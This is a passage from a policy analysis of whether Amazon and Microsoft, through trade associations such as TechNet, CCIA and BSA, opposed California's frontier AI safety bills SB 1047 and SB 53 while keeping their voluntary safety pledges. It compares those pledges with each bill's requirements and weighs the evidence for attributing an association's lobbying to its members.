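In New York, state filings did expose a campaign that Amazon had funded. New York Focus' *Amazon Quietly Bankrolled $5 Million Campaign Against NYC Delivery Bill* (2026) describes New York Delivers, a group that opposed a bill on the companies that run local delivery warehouses. The group presented itself as a coalition of small businesses, workers and some "national carriers". The Five Borough Jobs Campaign, a business coalition, paid for the group's advertising. Amazon provided nearly all of that coalition's funding in 2026, according to News From The States, which republished the article. The $5 million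 was by far Amazon's largest reported donation to a lobbying effort in the state.

Reporters could connect Amazon to the delivery campaign because it gave so much of the money and the campaign had a narrow purpose. Dues to TechNet or CCIA are much harder to trace, because many companies pay them and the associations work on many issues. Both cases show that hyperscalers sometimes oppose bills through other groups without saying so, but neither shows that Amazon or Microsoft did this on frontier AI.

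### Amazon and SB 1047, step by step

SB 1047 is the best bill for testing the link between Amazon and its associations, because it would have put direct duties on cloud companies.

Amazon very probably belonged to CCIA in 2024. The evidence that it belonged to TechNet is stronger, because Lovely listed it as a member that August, when the bill was before the Assembly.

TechNet and CCIA then signed the veto request of 6 September. The signatories called the checks on cloud customers "intrusive and unreasonable" (CCIA, 2024).

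Amazon's own lobbying report for July to September 2024, due on 31 October, should name SB 1047 if Amazon's lobbyists worked on the bill, but whether it does is unconfirmed. A mention would not show whether Amazon wanted a veto, changes to the cloud duties or something else. Amazon doesn't appear to have made a public statement on the bill.

This evidence shows that Amazon belonged to at least one association that asked Newsom to reject a bill with direct costs for Amazon's business, but not that Amazon asked for the letter, saw a draft or agreed with it.

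That gap matters because a trade association's position may not match a member's. Lovely also listed Anthropic and OpenAI as members of TechNet in August 2024. Amodei gave the bill cautious support later that month, and about two weeks afterwards TechNet asked Newsom to veto it. Guessing the companies' positions from TechNet's letter would have given the wrong answer for Anthropic and the right one for OpenAI.

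Amazon had a stronger commercial reason than Anthropic to dislike the bill, because it ran a large cloud business. It probably objected to the customer checks, or was at least glad that its associations did. There is less reason to think it wanted Newsom to veto the whole bill, since removing the cloud duties might have been enough. Amazon's comments on a draft of the letter, or a message asking TechNet to raise the issue, would settle much of this. Its quarterly lobbying report can't show Amazon's position, because California doesn't ask companies which side they took.

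## Whether indirect lobbying lets companies keep pledges and resist rules

The suspicion about Amazon and Microsoft is that they promised safety in their own names and fought safety laws through associations. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The company made a safety pledge.
2. It funded a trade association.
3. The association opposed a bill.
4. The bill would have made much of the pledge enforceable.
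5. The association's position was also the company's position.
6. The company therefore kept the credit for its pledge while resisting its enforcement.

There is good evidence for the first three steps. Amazon and Microsoft both signed the White House and Seoul commitments. Amazon very probably belonged to CCIA and TechNet when they opposed SB 1047, and it paid both in 2025, when they opposed SB 53 unless amended. Microsoft was a member of BSA, which opposed SB 53 outright. It is harder to establish how closely the bills matched the pledges and how much an association's letter shows about one of its members.

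### The pledges and the bills compared

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft had published a safety framework for frontier models when the associations were fighting SB 1047. At Seoul, both had agreed to publish one by the February 2025 summit in France. That month, Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework and Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework.

Both documents cover cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon adds the automation of AI research, and Microsoft adds models that can act with a high degree of autonomy. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses one of its thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

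The table compares both companies' 2023 and 2024 pledges with the final texts of the two California bills. The details of SB 53 come from the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Subject | Pledges | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Publish a redacted protocol | Publish one on ten set topics and comply with it |
| Tests for severe risks | Test models before release | Required before release | Describe the tests in the framework and publish summaries of the results |
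| Dangerous models | In the extreme case, no development or release, with thresholds the company sets | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the company must follow its own framework |
| Unreleased model weights | Protect them | Protect them, starting before training | Describe the protection in the framework and comply with it |
| Report on each new model | Publish one for significant models | Signed compliance statement | Publish one |
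| Outside scrutiny | Outside experts attack the model to find flaws | Yearly independent audit | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incidents | Share information about risks, with no deadline | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Protected | Protected |
| Shutdown capability | Nothing | Required | Nothing |
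| Checks on cloud customers | Nothing | Required | Nothing |
| Penalty | None | Share of computing cost, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 covered most of the same subjects as the pledges, but it left companies much less discretion. In their Seoul pledges, Amazon and Microsoft kept the right to set their own thresholds. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the model was below the company's threshold. The bill would also have required a shutdown capability and checks on cloud customers, which neither company had promised.

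A company could therefore intend to keep its pledge and still oppose SB 1047. Even Anthropic, which had cautiously supported the bill, later criticised its "prescriptive technical mandates" (Anthropic, 2025).

Opposition to SB 1047 is still weak evidence against the companies, because their associations never asked for a version limited to what the companies had promised. Anthropic had proposed something close to that in its first letter on the bill, which called for developers to write their own safety plans. The CalChamber coalition could have asked for something similar, but it told legislators that the bill could not be fixed.

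SB 53 is a better test. It mainly requires each company to publish a framework and comply with it, so each would largely have been bound by rules it wrote itself. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and SB 53 similarly gives them 30 days to publish a changed framework with a justification. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and named Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as having similar frameworks.

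The table largely supports Anthropic's account, although Anthropic did not name Amazon, had an interest in presenting the bill as undemanding, and was describing its competitors' practices from the outside. SB 53 mainly added deadlines for reporting incidents, whistleblower protections, regular summaries to the state about risks from internal use, and the fine.

The clearest conflict between a pledge and an association's position is in the Business Software Alliance's letter of August 2025. The association objected to making developers publish their safety protocols, arguing that this risked "creating a roadmap for bad actors to exploit". Microsoft, a member, had promised to publish such a document and had done so six months before the letter.

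The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because the Seoul text lets companies withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, and BSA was mainly worried about detailed descriptions of tests and safeguards. But the bill also allowed redactions, and BSA did not propose a shorter public version. BSA opposed requiring companies to do something Microsoft was already doing.

CCIA and TechNet, which Amazon funded, took positions that conflicted less with the pledges. By September, they had accepted in a joint letter with CalChamber that large developers would publish frameworks. They objected to the fine, the lack of a right to cure, the whistleblower rules and the duty to justify redactions. These are mostly objections to enforcement, as we would expect if indirect lobbying lets companies keep pledges and resist rules. But a company that intends to comply could also reasonably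 object to a large fine for a late document.

### Pledges as an argument against a law

The associations also used their members' pledges to argue against SB 1047. In an August 2024 alert to legislators, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote that "many of our members have signed on to the White House voluntary commitments". Two weeks later, the Chamber wrote to Newsom on behalf of CCIA, TechNet and others to ask for a veto, and said that many members had "actively supported" the commitments.

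Neither document names the members, but Amazon was almost certainly one of them, because it had signed the commitments and very probably belonged to both CCIA and TechNet. The coalition therefore used Amazon's commitments to argue against a binding rule, whether or not Amazon wanted it to.

The coalition cited the commitments in its case for national rules, writing that its members had signed because they wanted a consistent national approach and that federal agencies were already preparing guidance. But the commitments carried no penalty and their text anticipated binding rules, so they supported the case for a federal law better than the case for having no state law in the meantime.

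The coalition didn't say how well its members had kept their commitments. Amazon and Microsoft later scored above average in Wang and colleagues' study, but a legislator deciding whether to rely on the commitments needed to know how well all the signatories had kept them.

This argument may not have mattered much to Newsom. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted a long passage of his veto message. In it, he cited the federal guidance that the associations had also mentioned, but not the companies' promises, and he wrote that California should adopt safety protocols.

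The Business Software Alliance (BSA) made a similar argument in 2025. It contrasted SB 53 with the Group of Seven's code of conduct for advanced AI, which is also voluntary, and warned that the bill could conflict with such international efforts. BSA did not identify a specific conflict. The final law requires developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, so a company that followed the code could cite it there.

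Supporters of regulation drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The California legislature cited existing frameworks as a reason to pass SB 53, and Anthropic gave the same reason for supporting it. If companies already do most of what a bill requires, the bill adds little burden but also changes little for now. The two sides disagree about how long companies would keep doing it without a law.

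Anthropic argued that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is plausible, because a rival that tests less carefully saves money and can release its model sooner. But the argument concerns future pressure and is not evidence that Amazon or Microsoft had given in to it.

### Members that disagree, stay silent or object in private

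TechNet tells prospective members that it lobbies for "member-endorsed positions", but Anthropic's membership shows that TechNet doesn't need every member to endorse a position. Its letters are therefore not good evidence of what each member wants.

Anthropic was a member of TechNet in August 2024. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended SB 1047's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). About two weeks later TechNet asked Newsom to veto the bill. So either other members or TechNet's staff must have been able to set its position without Anthropic's agreement.

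The same thing may have happened again in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, and three days later TechNet was still registered as opposing the bill unless amended. TechNet had announced Anthropic's membership by April 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether Anthropic was still a member that September. The disagreement was narrower than the year before, because TechNet was asking for changes instead of a veto.

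Anthropic and its competitors still disagree about state AI safety legislation. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports on a Massachusetts Senate proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. When large AI companies disagree this openly, an association that includes several of them can't speak for all of them on AI safety.

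A member's silence, such as Amazon's on SB 1047, is harder to interpret. Amazon might not have noticed what TechNet was doing. TechNet says it worked on 775 bills in 45 states, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C., in 2024, and few members can have checked its position on all of them.

Amazon very probably knew that TechNet opposed SB 1047. TechNet says it sends every member a weekly report on its work on priority issues, and it had been signing letters against the bill since March. The bill would also have put new duties on Amazon's cloud business. There is no sign that Amazon objected to TechNet's position. This is good evidence that Amazon accepted the position, but weaker evidence that it asked for it.

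Public silence on SB 53 was also normal among large AI companies. Anthropic was the first of them to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, so most of its competitors had not publicly supported it at that point, whatever they thought of it.

A company may also object in private. Its lobbyist might ask TechNet to soften a letter, lose the argument and say nothing in public. To outsiders, this would look the same as agreement. Pfizer told reporters that it had tried and failed to change the US Chamber's position on climate, which outsiders would not otherwise have known.

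If a company privately disagreed with its trade association's letter, the letter would be weaker evidence of what the company wants. It would still have the same effect on legislators, who would read it as the view of an industry that included the company. The company can correct that impression by stating its own position, as Anthropic did on both California bills. Doing so might annoy the association's other members, but Anthropic appears to have stayed in TechNet after contradicting it on SB 1047.

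### Evidence for attribution

Membership alone is too weak to attribute an association's position to a company. Five further kinds of evidence would help:

- **Size of dues.** An association has more reason to listen to a member that pays a large share of its budget.
- **A board seat.** An executive on the board can object early and is more likely to know what the staff are doing.
- **A specific benefit.** A request that helps one company more than other members probably came from that company or from staff who had it in mind.
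- **Public dissent.** A company that publicly takes the opposite view should not have the association's position attributed to it on that bill.
- **Resignation.** Leaving over an issue is strong evidence of disagreement, because the company gives up everything else the association does for it.

The table applies them to the two companies' clearest links to opponents of the California bills.

| Evidence | Amazon with TechNet and CCIA | Microsoft with BSA |
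|---|---|---|
| Dues | At least $10,000 to each in 2025, exact amounts unknown | $100,000 to $499,999 in fiscal year 2018, no recent figure |
| Board seat | On TechNet's council in 2025 and 2026, and on CCIA's board in 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Specific benefit | Strong for the objection to SB 1047's customer checks, weak for SB 53 | Weak, since the objections would help any large developer |
| Public dissent | None known | None known |
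| Resignation | None known | None known |

The evidence is strongest for Amazon and the customer checks in SB 1047. Amazon's David Zapolsky was on TechNet's Executive Council in 2025 and was still listed in June 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether he was on it in 2024, when TechNet signed the letters on SB 1047. Few of the coalition's members ran data centres large enough for the checks to apply, and Amazon was one of the companies with the most to lose. Amazon probably wanted the coalition to object to the checks, even if it never said so.

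That conclusion doesn't extend to the rest of the letter. The coalition also objected to the bill's liability rules, its definition of critical harm and its use of computing power as a threshold. Many members had reasons to raise these points, and Anthropic's support for the bill shows that a frontier developer could disagree. Amazon had less of a special interest in SB 53, since that bill did not regulate cloud companies as such. The evidence suggests only that Amazon tolerated the opposition.

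Microsoft is harder to judge. It belonged to BSA, and it had an interest in avoiding audits, but so did OpenAI and any other member training models on that scale. Nothing in BSA's letter therefore points to Microsoft in particular.

Microsoft has also publicly supported lighter regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes Microsoft itself alongside TechNet, ITI, NetChoice and SIIA, so its support doesn't have to be inferred from its memberships. The list covers supporters of Senator Ted Cruz's framework for federal AI policy and of his SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. This is evidence that Microsoft prefers a lighter federal approach, but it doesn't show what Microsoft wanted from SB 53.

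### When companies leave

The French oil company Total, now TotalEnergies, left the American Petroleum Institute in January 2021 because of its lobbying on climate policy, after comparing the institute's positions with its own. Total objected that the institute had supported looser methane rules, belonged to a coalition that opposed subsidies for electric vehicles, and had backed candidates who opposed US participation in the Paris climate agreement.

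The institute endorsed a price on carbon two months later. Total's departure may have added to the pressure, but a new US president had also taken office, and other large members already supported a carbon price.

Total's decision is useful for judging Amazon and Microsoft because Total had much to gain from ordinary oil industry lobbying and still decided that the conflict with its public position was too great. It also shows that, before resigning, a company can compare its own position with the association's issue by issue and publish the result.

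The AI industry now has a similar case. In September 2026 Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ITI had urged Congress to remove three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment from the annual defence bill, and Anthropic supported all three. ITI said that opposing them was the "broad consensus position" of its members.

Axios lists Nvidia, Google and OpenAI among ITI's members. Nvidia sells the chips in question, so it had a much more direct interest in the letter than a software company. There was also some disagreement among members, despite the word "consensus". Anthropic was still a member when ITI sent the letter, and its departure left the remaining members more united.

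Anthropic gave up a valuable source of support when it left ITI. In March 2026, ITI had written to the Secretary of Defense to criticise his plan to treat a US company as a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute. The letter did not name Anthropic, but Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon AI safeguards clash* described it as the first significant support the company had received from the technology industry.

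Other associations defended Anthropic in the dispute. BSA, SIIA and TechNet joined CCIA in a letter to the White House, as CCIA (2026) announced. ITI and TechNet then joined CCIA in a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech*. Eighteen months earlier, TechNet had asked Newsom to veto a bill that Anthropic supported.

Companies stay in associations that sometimes work against them because they pay for help on many issues, some of which they can't predict, and would lose all of that help by leaving over one bill. Resigning is therefore strong evidence that a company disagrees with its association, while staying is only weak evidence that it agrees. Silence is stronger evidence of agreement than staying, because a company can state its own view on a bill without leaving.

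### Whether opposing a bill means opposing regulation

An association can reject one bill and support a better one. The coalition made this point in September 2024, when it told Newsom that it would support an executive order or a bill the following year. That commitment can be checked against the coalition's response to SB 53, which Wiener introduced four months later and which turned out much milder than SB 1047.

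CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet softened their position from opposing SB 1047 outright to opposing SB 53 unless amended, and they praised some of the changes. But they did not support SB 53 even after legislators had removed the audits and cut the maximum fine. In the letters discussed here, no association supports a state frontier AI bill as written.

BSA's support for the federal draft of June 2026 weakens the charge that it opposes all regulation. That support shows BSA can accept strict rules in return for uniform ones, though not that it would have accepted strict rules without that benefit. CCIA is harder to defend against the same charge because it also asked the governors of Connecticut and Illinois to veto their states' bills.

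There is less evidence about the companies' own views. Microsoft said it preferred federal legislation to SB 1047, and its support for Cruz's framework is consistent with that. Amazon's view is unknown. A company could show that it objected only to a particular bill by saying which binding rules it would accept, as Anthropic did.

### When the objections are correct

Some of the associations' technical objections were right. SB 1047 did not make clear who "operates" a computing cluster that several companies share, and frontier AI safety audits still have no generally accepted standards. Legislators needed to hear this, and trade associations often know the details better than committee staff. If Amazon paid for that expertise, it was not necessarily trying to avoid its pledge.

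The coalition kept telling legislators that cloud companies would have to predict whether customers meant to deploy a covered model, even after Wiener had changed the wording to fix this problem. This could have been carelessness, since staff often reuse old letters, but it still suggests that the coalition's opposition didn't depend on that objection.

On SB 53, the associations had stronger grounds for continuing. Legislators had replaced a graded scale of fines with a single maximum of $1 million per violation and had not granted the 60-day right to cure that the associations kept asking for. The associations could reasonably say that their concerns about enforcement had grown, even as others had shrunk.

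An objection can also be both correct and convenient. BSA was right that the market for AI auditors was immature, and Microsoft would have avoided a cost if legislators had accepted the point. A company's motive matters only to the claim that it is insincere about its pledge, not to whether the objection is right.

### Whether a company can keep its pledge without a law

Amazon and Microsoft can keep a promise voluntarily while opposing a law that would enforce it. None of the evidence about their trade associations shows that either company broke its commitments.

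A letter from TechNet or BSA therefore does not show that a member was insincere in its pledges. A company may intend to keep them and still oppose a bill because it dislikes legal risk, expects a state agency to misunderstand its technology, or worries that one modest law will lead to stricter ones elsewhere. The last worry turned out to be realistic, since Illinois added an audit requirement within a year of California's law.

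A voluntary pledge is less reliable than a law even if the company fully intends to keep it. New executives can change a framework, and a competitor's release can give the company more reason not to delay its own. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, but the company must publish the change with a justification and must follow the framework while it is in force.

A company that opposes enforcement keeps the ability to abandon its pledge with little consequence, whether or not it plans to, and the public bears the risk that it will. This is the strongest version of the argument because it relies on the difference between a pledge and a law, not on guesses about executives' motives. But it still needs evidence that the company itself opposed the law, and that evidence is weak for Microsoft and limited for Amazon.

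### Concealment and the ordinary effect of joint representation

Associations have views of their own. Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote or veto. Association staff can also win their boards' approval and attract new members by fighting many bills. A company may therefore fund opposition that its executives never discussed.

This weakens the claim that the company planned the opposition, but the company is still partly responsible for it. Amazon's and Microsoft's dues help pay the staff who write the letters. Microsoft reviews its memberships every year, and Amazon describes some of its payments as supporting "indirect lobbying". Even if the two companies don't follow every bill, they can't claim not to know what associations generally do with money.

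Research on business associations suggests why this arrangement is so common. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a group benefit from its success whether or not they contribute, so each has an incentive to leave the work to others. If an association defeats a bill, every affected company benefits, including those that stayed silent. A company that opposes the bill in its own name gets no additional benefit but receives most of the criticism.

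Olson was writing about the cost of collective action in general, but his reasoning also applies to reputation. A company with a public safety pledge has more to lose from openly opposing a bill than a company without one, so it has more reason to let the trade association speak for it. This can happen without any plan to deceive, if nobody in the company sees a reason to issue a statement.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might bend US policy towards private interests. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers pay attention to, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. These are opinions from a small group, so they show which channels the experts worry about but don't measure how much any channel changed a law.

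Deliberate concealment is a more serious charge, which would mean that a company told the public one thing while secretly asking an association to do another, or hid its role in a campaign. Google's emails about AB 566 and Amazon's funding of the campaign against New York's delivery bill come close to this, because the public saw a small-business petition or coalition but not the company behind it.

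In the case of frontier AI bills, the companies' links to trade associations are public. Amazon publishes the names of the associations it pays, BSA named Microsoft in a footnote to its letter on SB 53, and TechNet lists Amazon's representative on its website. But the public can't see whether the companies asked for, accepted or resisted a particular letter.

Microsoft's position on SB 1047 is the closest case to possible concealment. The company told reporters it was neutral but reportedly also sent legislators a long letter about the bill. The text of that letter would show whether the public statement was misleading, and would be better evidence on this question than any further information about which associations Microsoft belonged to.
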